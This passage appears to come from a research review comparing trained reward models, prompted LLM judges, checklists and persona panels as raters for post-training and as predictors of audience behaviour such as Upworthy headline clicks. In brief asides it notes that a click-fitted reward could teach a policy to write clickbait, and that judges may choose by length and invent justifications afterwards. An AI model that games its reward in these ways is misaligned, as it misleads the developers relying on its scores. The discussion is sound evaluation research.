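These results come from small models that are now several generations old. The closest modern equivalent is *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy several times with the same prompts, settings and computing budget, changing only the reward.

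One reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters. For another, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a prompted language model, rated each response directly from 0 to 10. For a third, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt before training began, and the Qwen model marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met. Weng and colleagues also tried combinations of rewards, including one with short programs that checked requirements such as word counts.

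| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Direct rating | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and direct rating | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, direct rating and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as using a certain number of paragraphs. Training with direct rating raised the IFEval score by 7.5 points, while training with the reward model lowered it slightly. On WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, the reward model raised the score by 8.3 points, three times as much as direct rating did. Open-ended writing is closer to the tasks for which a developer would want a simulated audience, so the WritingBench result counts against direct rating.

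Direct rating may have struggled because a single overall score becomes less useful as the policy improves. As in GRPO, each output's reward counts only relative to the average for its group of 16 outputs to the same prompt. Weng and colleagues explain that the outputs become more similar in overall quality as training continues. If all 16 receive an 8, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from them. In their main experiments, they therefore reduced the weight of the overall rating to zero by the end of training and relied on the rubrics and programs instead.

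GPT-4.1 graded WritingBench, and no people judged these results. Language models may give high ratings to the same writing, which would normally favour the policy trained on direct ratings, so the reward model's win is more convincing. However, Skywork-Reward-V2 also partly reflects AI judgement. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* reports that people verified some of its labels, language models curated the rest, and the model was trained on 26 million pairs. The test therefore compares a prompted scorer with a trained one rather than AI judgement with human judgement.

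### Checklists instead of one overall rating

A rater's usefulness also depends on what the developer asks it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of asking the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for its judgement. The simplest was an overall rating from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 tries. The second had separate ratings for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. The third used a checklist of yes-or-no questions written for each prompt.

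The language model wrote each checklist by looking at several answers of varying quality and listing the ways an answer could fail, with a weight for each item. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the checklist asks whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. The judge then scored each answer on each item, and a program helped check the items it could.

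Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no scorer during training. The starting policy generated two answers to each of many real user prompts, and each scoring method picked the better one. DPO then made the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Because every method scored only the starting policy's answers, the reward models could not become outdated as the policy changed, and direct rating could not benefit from its main theoretical advantage.

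| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | InFoBench | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 42.8 | 36.2 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 82.6 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 50.3 | 41.5 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 79.4 |
| ArmoRM reward model (8B) | 46.4 | 38.1 | 83.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Prompted judge, overall rating | 44.4 | 33.4 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 81.5 |
| Prompted judge, four ratings | 47.9 | 38.7 | 80.0 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
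| Prompted judge, checklist | 48.4 | 37.1 | 84.1 | 72.6 | 84.4 |

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates in general conversation, adjusted here for style in Arena-Hard and for length in AlpacaEval. The other three benchmarks measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. Again, no people took part. Programs check the answers in IFEval, and language models judge some or all of the answers in the rest.

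The overall rating trained a worse policy than the Skywork reward model did on both conversation benchmarks, and on AlpacaEval the policy scored lower than it had before training. On IFEval and FollowBench, both signals lowered the policy's scores, but the rating lowered them slightly less. Weng and colleagues found a better result for direct rating on IFEval. Their rater was a newer model, and over a third of their training prompts came from a dataset built for instruction following. Either could explain the difference.

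Asking the same judge for four ratings added 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and put the judge slightly ahead of ArmoRM on both conversation benchmarks. Checklists were the only method that improved the policy on all five benchmarks, but the paper's title is too broad because the Skywork reward model did better than checklists in general conversation.

An overall rating can miss a large difference in quality. For the Spanish translation, one answer was correct and the other was a jumble of words and symbols from several languages, but the judge rated both 100 out of 100 overall. With the checklist, it scored them 95.2 and 0. Skywork also gave the two answers different scores, but it could give very different scores to answers that were about equally good. For a request to write a sentence with the word "dense", it scored two acceptable sentences 33.1 and 8.0, while their checklist scores differed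 by less than a point.

### Training the judge

A developer can also train an LLM judge on preference data while keeping its written reasoning. The resulting generative reward model writes an evaluation before it chooses the better response. Two papers from November 2026 report training Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters this way.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained a judge to list the differences between two answers, mark which ones matter, turn those into criteria and then choose the better answer. During reinforcement learning, the judge received a reward only if it chose correctly, and the size of the reward depended on how well its stated differences matched a reference list. This discourages the judge from guessing by length and inventing a justification afterwards. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, pursued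 the same aim with a judge called STEP-GRM. They used a separate model, which did not see the judge's final choice, to check its verdict on each criterion.

Both teams used their judges to label pairs for DPO, starting from the same policy as Viswanathan and colleagues. The Arena-Hard scores in the table below are not adjusted for style, so they differ from those above.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
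|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Prompted judge, overall rating | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| RightDiff (8B) | 56.4 | 42.5 |
| STEP-GRM (8B) | 56.6 | 42.1 |

The trained judges do slightly better than a conventional reward model over three times their size, and much better than the prompted judge. The differences among the trained judges and the reward model are small enough to be noise, and language models graded both benchmarks.

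The two papers do not add independent evidence against prompted judges, though. Their figures for the prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B, and the Skywork model match those of Viswanathan and colleagues to the decimal place, so both teams appear to have reused the earlier results. GPT-4o, the best prompted judge in either paper, was tested only on how often it picked the better answer. It averaged 79.6% over two benchmarks, compared with 81.1% for RightDiff and 81.5% for STEP-GRM.

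One accuracy test helps separate the effect of training from the effect of the question. Chen and colleagues prompted an untrained judge to produce the same kind of structured evaluation as RightDiff. The untrained judge agreed with human preferences on 68.2% of pairs, and the fully trained version on 77.7%. The test pairs came from HelpSteer3, a dataset that also supplied some of the training data, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar material.

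### Where prompted and trained raters stand on RewardBench 2

Accuracy tests have covered far more raters than policy-training experiments have, though accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well a rater will train a policy. One widely used test is RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). For most of its 1,865 prompts, the rater has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. These prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth part, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", tests whether a rater scores all the correct answers similarly and above the wrong ones.

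In June 2025, prompted and trained raters scored about the same. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 77.2%, just ahead of a trained reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, with 76.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. The strengths of Gemini and the reward model differed in a way that fits the training results of Weng and colleagues. Gemini did much better on precise instructions (55.3% against 37.2%) and mathematics (81.1% against 69.9%), while the reward model was better at spotting off-topic answers (95.4% against 86.7%).

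Trained reward models have since overtaken plain prompting in the available comparisons. Weng and colleagues list Skywork-Reward-V2 at 84.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. Their own prompted rater, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 80.0% with a direct rating and 85.1% with rubrics and programs added, so more elaborate prompting can close the gap. In October 2026, *CLM-as-a-Judge* reported a wider gap on a subset of the benchmark, with the same Skywork model at 87.6% and a prompted Qwen3-32B at 73.2%. None of these comparisons includes the strongest language models of late 2026, which may well do better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 raters, lists the benchmark as not saturated, so scores can still improve.

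RewardBench 2 mostly tests how well a rater spots errors rather than how well it predicts taste. Malik and colleagues avoided labels based on preferences because people disagree about them, so a high score is only weak evidence that a rater could stand in for a particular audience.

Malik and colleagues also found that, in reinforcement learning, a reward model can be much worse at training a policy from a different model family. Weng and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with a reward model built on Llama, while their prompted rater was another Qwen model. Viswanathan and colleagues paired a Qwen policy with reward models built on Gemma and Llama, although they used DPO rather than reinforcement learning. A reward model built on Qwen might have done better, so both studies may understate what a trained reward model can do.

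## Which predicts real audiences better, a prompted LLM or a model trained on audience data?

A model trained on clicks is much better than a prompted LLM at predicting which headline readers will click. Training also improved predictions of likes on short videos. It gave no clear advantage in predicting which news story a particular reader would open, as long as the prompted model could see that reader's past clicks. In one study, prompted models did well at predicting what people say they would buy, but the only trained model in the comparison was weak.

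These studies measure prediction, and none of them trained a policy, so they can't show which rater would teach a policy to write better.

### The Upworthy headline tests

The news site Upworthy's archive of randomised headline tests, which Jung and An used, is the largest public source of data on this question. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) lists the results for an article about gas drilling. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" drew 15 clicks from 2,675 showings, and "How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes" drew 19 from 2,639. A headline that called Yoko Ono the only thing standing between New York and catastrophe drew 34 from 2,734.

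Headlines were assigned to readers at random, so a difference in click rates within a test reflects the headline rather than who saw it. The archive covers 32,487 tests and 538 million showings from January 2013 to April 2015. For about half a year, however, a caching fault made the site serve one version at a time instead of randomising. According to *TEA-Time* (2026), the archive's maintainers estimate that this affected about 22% of the tests. Jung and An left out the tests from that period.

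They trained their models on tests from before October 2014 and evaluated them on later ones, so the models had to predict future clicks. From each test, they took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, if both had appeared with the same image and introduction and the difference was statistically significant. In the drilling test, the Yoko Ono headline had a clearly higher click rate than the one about the water supply (p = 0.009), but its lead over the other headline could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.054).

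This gave 4,928 pairs for training and 2,892 for evaluation. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the headline with the higher click rate, so random guessing gets 50%. A third of the later tests had no pair with a clear winner, so they do not count towards this measure.

People find this task hard too. When Ye and colleagues showed people pairs of headlines with significantly different click rates and asked which was catchier, the answers were not significantly better than guessing. Reward models are usually fitted to paid labellers' choices, so they might predict clicks badly. Jung and An's trained models learned from clicks, so their success is not evidence that the usual kind of reward model would predict clicks well.

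### Two ways to learn from clicks

Jung and An's pair-level method shows the model up to eight headlines from one test, labelled A, B, C and so on, and asks which one readers clicked most. Training adjusts the model until the probabilities it gives to the letters match the headlines' shares of the click rate. The three drilling headlines had click rates of 0.56%, 0.72% and 1.24%, so their shares are 22%, 29% and 49%. If $q_j$ is the share of headline $j$ and $p_j$ is the model's probability for its letter, the loss is

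$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \sum_j q_j \log \frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

which is zero when the probabilities match the shares exactly.

The count-level method scores one headline at a time and uses the raw numbers of showings and clicks. The model gives headline $h_{ij}$, the $j$th headline for article $i$, a score $\ell(h_{ij})$. A separate term $\alpha_i$ stands for the appeal of the article itself, and the predicted click rate is

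$$r_{ij} = \sigma\big(\alpha_i + \ell(h_{ij})\big)$$

With $n_{ij}$ showings and $c_{ij}$ clicks, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{count}} = -\sum_{i,j} \big[c_{ij}\log r_{ij} + (n_{ij}-c_{ij})\log(1-r_{ij})\big]$$

The article term $\alpha_i$ keeps a story's popularity from raising its headlines' scores. If 3% of visitors click on an article under every headline, $\alpha_i$ accounts for this and the headlines' scores stay equal. The counts also show how much evidence there is for each click rate.

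Jung and An had expected the count-level method to win, but the two methods were about equally accurate, at 87.4% and 86.5% (95% interval for the difference: −0.2 to 2.0 points). Their mathematics partly explains this. When click rates are around 1% and headlines are shown a similar number of times, the two losses are nearly the same apart from how much weight each test gets. Using the ordinary reward-model loss, which uses only which headline won, instead of the counts lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. A standard reward model trained on clicks would therefore be almost as accurate.

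### Accuracy on headlines

| Predictor | Use of click data | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | None | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got the higher click rate | None | 72.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with answers | In the prompt | 71.2% |
| Classifier on weighted word counts | Training | 69.4% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings | Training | 74.7% |
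| Qwen3-0.6B, count-level | Training | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, pair-level | Training | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, count-level | Training | 87.4% |

A simple classifier using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, did slightly better than Opus, a far larger model. The 8-billion-parameter model did little better than guessing before it was trained on clicks, but afterward it made about half as many mistakes as Opus. Even a trained model with 0.6 billion parameters beat Opus by 11 points.

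More elaborate prompting helped only a little. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus reached 73.7% with more reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, matching the embedding classifier. A weighted mix of eight personas reached 71.0% on the same subset. The solved examples raised Sonnet's accuracy from 62.8% to 71.2%, but they came from the same data that the 8B model was trained on to reach 86.5%. Opus did much better than the prompted 8B model, so a stronger prompted model might further narrow the gap with the trained one.

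Part of the 8B model's weakness comes from how the question is asked. It got 57.0% right when Jung and An asked which headline had the higher click rate, but 53.7% when they asked which one it would click. In a separate test on 2,292 pairs, the same change of question lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 68.0% to 65.5% and that of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 from 61.4% to 51.1%. Persona prompts for simulated audiences normally ask the model to answer as the reader, so it may work better to ask the model to predict what readers will do.

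Memorization of the public archive probably doesn't explain the trained models' lead. Given the first half of a headline, the untrained 8B model completed it exactly 0.17% of the time, and it reproduced winners no more often than losers. Jung and An did not run this check on the commercial models, but memorizing the published winners would have helped those models and narrowed the gap.

#### How far the trained model's lead extends

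The pair-level method's accuracy rose from 77.8% with a quarter of the training tests to 84.5% with half, but only to 86.5% with all 7,537. Jung and An also checked whether a model can judge a type of headline absent from its training data. Removing every pair with a question headline from training did not measurably change a trained model's accuracy on questions. Training the same kind of model only on tests from before late June 2013 and evaluating it on 2015 headlines lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, partly because there was less training data. All the headlines came from one publisher, so these checks don't show how well the model would predict another site's readers.

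Ye and colleagues had earlier found the same ordering with older models. In the July 2024 version of *LOLA*, GPT-4 without examples picked the winner of a pair of headlines 57% of the time, compared with 83% for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The November version used a harder test, picking the best of all the headlines for an article. GPT-4 was right 38% of the time and the fine-tuned Llama 47%, compared with 33% for guessing. Examples with wrong answers helped GPT-4 about as much as examples with right ones, which suggests that it learned the format of the task from them rather than what readers click.

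Jung and An's count-level model found the best headline in only 47% of tests, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on clear pairs therefore overstates how well these models choose among several good headlines. It may also overstate their accuracy during training, since two drafts from the same policy are often alike. In the third of pairs with the closest click rates, the trained 0.6B model got 79.8% right and Opus got 67.3%. In the third with the largest differences, they got 87.1% and 77.5%.

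### The question-mark error

Prompted models underestimate how much question marks hurt Upworthy headlines. In the test pairs, headlines with a question mark lost more often, with a correlation of −0.174 between having one and winning. The prompted 8B model instead picked headlines with question marks more often (+0.075). Opus picked them less often, but the correlation was less than half as strong as the real one (−0.072). After training on clicks, the 8B model came close to the real pattern (−0.165).

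Random mistakes could weaken this correlation but not reverse it. To check whether they explained Opus's weaker correlation, Jung and An randomly corrupted the answers of a classifier trained on clicks until it was only as accurate as Opus. The corrupted classifier still penalised questions more than Opus did. Jung and An added this test after seeing the correlations, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons. Sonnet, Haiku and another version of the 8B model also showed little or none of the penalty.

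Repeated sampling would not average out a systematic error like this one. A policy trained on the prompted 8B model's answers could learn to write more questions and lose clicks as a result, although nobody has run this experiment.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found the same error with another model and a different selection of tests from the archive. The Spotify researchers compared question headlines with other headlines in 417 tests, whether or not the test had a clear winner. Questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points on average. They then asked gpt-4o-mini, the model El and Zou used to simulate customers, to predict each headline's click rate, and averaged ten answers. Its predictions implied a drop of 0.045 percentage points, in the right direction but only 39% of the real size.

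Persson and colleagues then calibrated the predictions, using recorded clicks to learn what real click rate goes with each prediction. The best calibrated estimate was a drop of 0.079 points, or 68% of the real drop. They describe the gap as closed in the abstract, and the remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance. Calibration has limited value for a method such as El and Zou's, which uses only which draft won, because the same drafts still win if calibration only stretches the scores.

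Prompted models can also overpredict positive responses. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026), a prompted judge that predicted whether users would play or skip a recommended item answered "play" three times as often as it should have. Fine-tuning on real choices reduced this to 1.8 times. Training the judge to prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one improved its score by 28% on a measure that weights plays and skips equally.

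### Where the advantage shrinks or disappears

Jung and An repeated the comparison on three other kinds of behaviour, with Sonnet as the prompted model. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Behaviour | Guessing | Prompted | Trained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes per view, from titles and descriptions of frames | 50 | 58.0 | 78.0 |
| News clicks, reader unknown | 22 | 28.7 | 31.0 |
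| News clicks, with the reader's history | 22 | 38.6 | 38.1 |
| Watch time, viewer unknown | 50 | 53.5 | 55.9 |
| Watch time, with the viewer's history | 50 | 59.4 | 56.1 |

The likes came from a Chinese video platform, and the models predicted whether a video was in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view. The trained model led by 20 points on 200 new videos. Some of this lead may come from using length as a simple cue. In an earlier sample without the frame descriptions, a model that used only length got 68.6% right, compared with 71.8% for the trained model and 60.6% for Sonnet. On the 124 new videos that Jung and An could match by length, the lead with frame descriptions was about 15 points, with a wide interval of 3 to 27.

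For news, the models had to pick which headline a reader clicked from up to five shown to that reader on Microsoft's MSN site. Both models improved by about nine points when they also saw up to ten headlines the reader had clicked before. On 3,000 new examples, the trained model scored 0.5 points lower than Sonnet, with an interval from −2.1 to 1.2, so neither had a clear advantage.

This is a good result for prompting, but it does not show that an LLM can do without audience data, because the history is a record of real behaviour, supplied in the prompt instead of through training. El and Zou's invented customers have no such record. The history helped Sonnet only with predictions about that reader, and made no difference when Jung and An asked which article had the highest click rate overall.

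To test predictions of watch time, Jung and An used pairs of videos that a Chinese app had inserted at random into the same person's feed on the same day. The models read only the captions and had to predict which video the person watched for more than 18 seconds or to the end. None of the models did well, perhaps because a caption gives little information about whether a video will hold someone's attention. Adding the viewer's history improved Sonnet's score by six points but made almost no difference to the trained model's. Jung and An think their training setup failed to teach the model to use the history, so another setup might do better.

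Except for the watch-time pairs, these datasets also lack the random assignment used in the headline tests. A recommendation system chose what people saw, so a model trained on these datasets may partly learn the system's choices instead of people's tastes.

### Designs and products

Jung and An's datasets record behaviour. Other studies have compared prompted models with what people say they prefer, and the results are mixed.

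*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT models' choices with those of 2,073 people in 29 design tests that organisations had run for their own work. The tests contained 78 tasks, in which people chose between alternatives such as screen layouts, illustrations or wordings. GPT-4.1 was given the same designs and a description of the audience, and its most popular choice matched people's in 53% of tasks. The newer GPT-5.2 matched in 65%. Some tasks offered more than two designs, so guessing would match less than half the time. 78 tasks are too few to rule out an improvement of this size, although the paper concludes that the newer model is no better because the difference was not statistically significant.

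GPT's votes differed significantly from people's in 44% of tasks. That figure rose to 91% when each simulated participant had a separate persona, because the votes then clustered on too few designs. GPT's explanations were also poor. Some praised the visibility of buttons that were identical in every design, and none expressed dislike of all the options, as some people's did. Such explanations would be a weak basis for the text feedback that El and Zou used in training.

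Kuric and colleagues did not train a model for comparison, so their results show a weakness of prompting but don't show that training works better. All three researchers work for UXtweak, which has a commercial interest in research with real people and whose platform the organisations used to run their tests.

#### Semantic similarity rating

The best result for prompting comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to give this rating as a particular customer, it nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5.

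Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, lets the simulated customer answer in words. A separate model turns the answer into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of five reference statements, from one that rules out a purchase to one that makes it very likely. If $s_r$ is the similarity to the statement for rating $r$, the probability of that rating is

$$p(r) = \frac{s_r - \min_k s_k}{\sum_{m=1}^{5}\big(s_m - \min_k s_k\big)}$$

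Suppose the similarities are 0.30, 0.34, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.42. Subtracting the smallest leaves 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.12. Dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, for an average rating of 3.9. The subtraction matters because even opposite statements about buying have similar embeddings. Maier and colleagues averaged the probabilities over six sets of reference statements.

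Across the 57 products, the simulated customers' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.72. Even a second group of people would not match the first perfectly, so Maier and colleagues estimated the highest achievable correlation by repeatedly splitting the participants in half and comparing the halves. Semantic similarity rating reached 90% of that maximum, compared with about 80% for direct ratings.

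Semantic similarity rating also beat a trained model on the same products, reaching 88% of the ceiling compared with 65%. But this is weak evidence about training in general. The trained model was a set of decision trees that received only five facts about each person and three about each product (its category, price tier and source), while the simulated customers read the full product description. A fair competitor would be a language model fine-tuned to predict ratings from the same descriptions.

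The prompted method also used some human data. Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand for these 57 surveys and acknowledge that they don't know how well the statements would work elsewhere. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that natural wording made the conversion from text to ratings 29 percentage points more accurate than formal wording did, so the choice of wording can matter a great deal.

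A model can also match the spread of people's ratings without ranking products well. Removing the demographic details from Gemini's prompt raised the similarity between its spread of ratings and people's from 0.82 to 0.91, but its ability to tell popular products from unpopular ones fell from 92% of the ceiling to 50%. Without personas, the simulated customers gave almost every product a high rating. The ranking matters more for training a policy, because the policy learns from differences between drafts.

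Accurate averages can also hide errors about particular groups. Maier and colleagues' simulated customers reproduced some effects of age and income but not those of gender or region. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, point out that the remedy for such errors depends on their cause. If a panel has too many young city dwellers, a developer can give them less weight. But if the model overestimates how much they want the product, reweighting won't help, and the developer needs real responses to correct the estimate.

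### Should the score predict clicks at all?

People's revealed preferences, such as clicks and purchases, can conflict with the preferences they state in surveys. When they do, the better predictor of behaviour may be the worse training signal. Readers may click on a headline that withholds the point of the story and regret it afterwards. A reward model fitted to clicks would score that headline highly, and a policy trained on that reward model would write more headlines like it. Jung and An acknowledge that developers could use their model to optimise clickbait. A rater that reflects what readers say they want would predict fewer of these clicks but might still train a better headline writer.

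However, this argument supports prompted LLMs only if their mistakes match what people say they want, and nobody has shown this. Jung and An describe the 8B model's preference for question headlines as a sign of stated preferences, but they did not survey any readers, and readers may not say they like question headlines either. The answers in Ye and colleagues' survey differed from the clicks, but that does not mean they matched the prompted models' output.

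The models may instead reflect conventional wisdom about what works. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from the company Squoosh, Dooskin (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict from screenshots which version won in each of 330 real web page tests. The model did only slightly better than chance, and its predictions matched the recorded winner more often when the test result was not statistically significant than when it was. Dooskin attributes this to assumptions about good design that the model shares with the people who compiled the results. A policy trained on such scores would learn to please design experts instead of users.

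Stated preferences also have limits. The products in Maier and colleagues' surveys were hypothetical, so we can't tell from the surveys whether people who rated a product 5 would have bought it. If the developer's goal is a behaviour, such as a purchase or a donation, the argument about clickbait is no reason to prefer a prompted rater, and the headline results favour training on records of that behaviour.

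## Does a panel of personas rate better than a single LLM?

Personas do not reliably make an LLM a better rater. On Upworthy headlines, a ten-persona panel picked the winner much less often than the same model did when it answered as a typical reader. Another panel beat a single judge at rating user interfaces, but little of the improvement came from the personas. Persona prompts also seem least accurate for small and minority groups, and capturing those groups' views is one of the main reasons to use a panel.

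Most of these studies compare a panel with a single prompted LLM, so they can show what personas add but not whether a panel could match a reward model.

### The case for a panel, and its limit

Averaging ratings reduces random error, whether they come from a panel of personas or from repeated runs of one generic rater. The argument for using personas is that they might represent groups whose reactions a single score hides. Suppose one joke delights younger readers and offends older ones, while another mildly amuses everybody. Both could average 5 out of 10, and the developer would need the separate ratings to see which joke gave offence.

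The benefit of averaging depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes. Let each of $k$ raters make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two raters' errors. The error in their average then has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\,\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big)$$

If the errors were uncorrelated, the average of $k_{\text{eff}}$ raters would have a variance of $\sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of independent raters:

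$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With no correlation between them, 20 personas are equivalent to 20 independent raters. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.9, and a thousand personas to only 2.0, because the effective number of raters cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The same arithmetic limits the gain from averaging several reward models.

Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that all the raters share, such as too much tolerance for headlines phrased as questions. A shared bias is harmless if it raises every draft's rating equally.

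Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When choosing the better of two chatbot answers, they were equivalent to 2.0. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation on the sentence task to 0.46. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent.

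The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time on the sentence task, which is better than the panel's average member (67.5%) and about the same as its best (71.8%). On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a developer can't tell which model is best without the right answers, so a panel can still be a sensible choice when nobody has them.

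Kohli did not test personas and notes that persona prompts could change the correlation. El and Zou's 20 simulated customers all came from one model. If their errors also correlated at 0.39, the panel would be equivalent to 2.4 independent raters.

Personas can lower the correlation between raters' errors and still make the panel's average less accurate. Suppose each rater's error has a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.5, and the average of 20 raters has an error variance of 1.05. If more colourful personas triple the variance of the individual part without making anyone more accurate, the correlation falls to 0.25 and the effective number of raters rises from 1.9 to 3.5, but the error variance of the average rises to 1.15. To improve the average much, personas have to reduce the error that all the raters share.

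### Ten personas against a typical reader

*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten personas with a single generic prompt on 190 headline tests from the Upworthy archive, each with a statistically clear winner. One model rated every headline three times as each persona, scoring from 0 to 1 how likely the persona was to click on it. The same model also rated every headline 30 times as "a typical U.S. social-media news reader in 2014". Both methods used 30 ratings per headline, so neither had the advantage of averaging more ratings. The generic prompt also gives the model a role, so the comparison tests the detailed personas rather than role-play in general.

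The table shows how often each method gave the winning headline the highest average rating. If several headlines tied for the top, the method received a share of the credit.

| Model | Ten personas | Generic reader | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% | 15.7 (7.1 to 24.0) |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% | 19.7 (10.6 to 28.7) |

These tests are part of a larger set of 399 in which random guessing would pick the winner about 30% of the time, so the panel was not far above chance.

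With Gemini, the generic reader gave every headline the same average rating in 51 of the 188 tests with complete data, whereas the panel did so in only three. The panel produced a ranking more often, but its rankings were only weakly related to the clicks. In training, a wrong ranking does more harm than a tie, because it pushes the policy toward the worse draft instead of just wasting a comparison.

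The persona descriptions may have caused some of the errors. One persona is a 60-year-old man who distrusts hyped headlines, another is a retiree who avoids headlines that feel like tricks, and a third is a professional tired of repetitive viral formats. At least half of the ten descriptions include a similar dislike. Upworthy's readers may have disliked hype too, but they often clicked on it. A model that takes the descriptions literally would mark down headlines that did well. Maiorano did not test this or any other explanation. In a supplementary analysis, the panel did worse than the generic reader under all six ways of combining the ratings, including the median and head-to-head votes, so the averaging rule is probably not the cause.

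#### How far the result extends

Maiorano tested one fixed panel with one prompt and describes the study as exploratory, partly because the results of these headline tests were already known from earlier analyses. The study also used only tests with clear winners, which leaves out the close contests that may be common in training. The difference in finding the worst headline was smaller and could be due to chance. The prompts described readers on social media, but the archive recorded clicks on Upworthy's own site.

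Some of the tests also came from the period when Upworthy's randomisation may have failed. Without them, the generic reader still led by 11.4 points with Gemini and 22.4 with GPT-4.1, and both intervals excluded zero. But its lead in ranking all the headlines in a test was no longer clear with Gemini. Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate responses to marketing copy, but this result does not obviously serve that interest.

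Supplementary data from Reddit, by contrast, favor the panel. People often repost the same image there under different titles, and the panel picked the title with the highest share of upvotes 40.3% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the generic reader. This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the titles at random, the time of posting can affect votes, and the records do not show how the roughly 600 sets of titles were chosen from a larger collection. Ties went to whichever title came first in the data. Neither method's full ranking of the titles had any clear relation to the votes.

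The earlier studies of prediction also had mixed results. Personas did not help with Jung and An's headlines or Kuric and colleagues' designs, but demographic details helped rank the products in Maier and colleagues' surveys. Personas might help more when a product's appeal depends on who the buyer is, as it does with personal care products, but no study has tested this directly.

### A panel that beat a single judge

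The best result for a panel comes from *Beyond a Single Judge*, which tested ratings of user interfaces. Fourteen language models each designed interfaces for 500 requests, such as one for a landing page or a login form. Five people rated each of the 7,000 resulting screenshots from 1 to 5 on qualities such as usability and trust. Claude Opus 4.6 then rated the same screenshots in several ways.

The full method uses five personas, chosen to include two similar ones and two very different ones. Each persona has stored answers to questions about what it wants from an interface, and its ratings must be consistent with them. The personas then read each other's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. In the average, ratings count for more if they come from personas that have relevant expertise or resemble the interface's intended users.

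| Method | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| One rating, no persona | 0.716 |
| Average of five differently worded prompts, no personas | 0.789 |
| Five personas | 0.811 |
| Five personas with stored answers | 0.891 |
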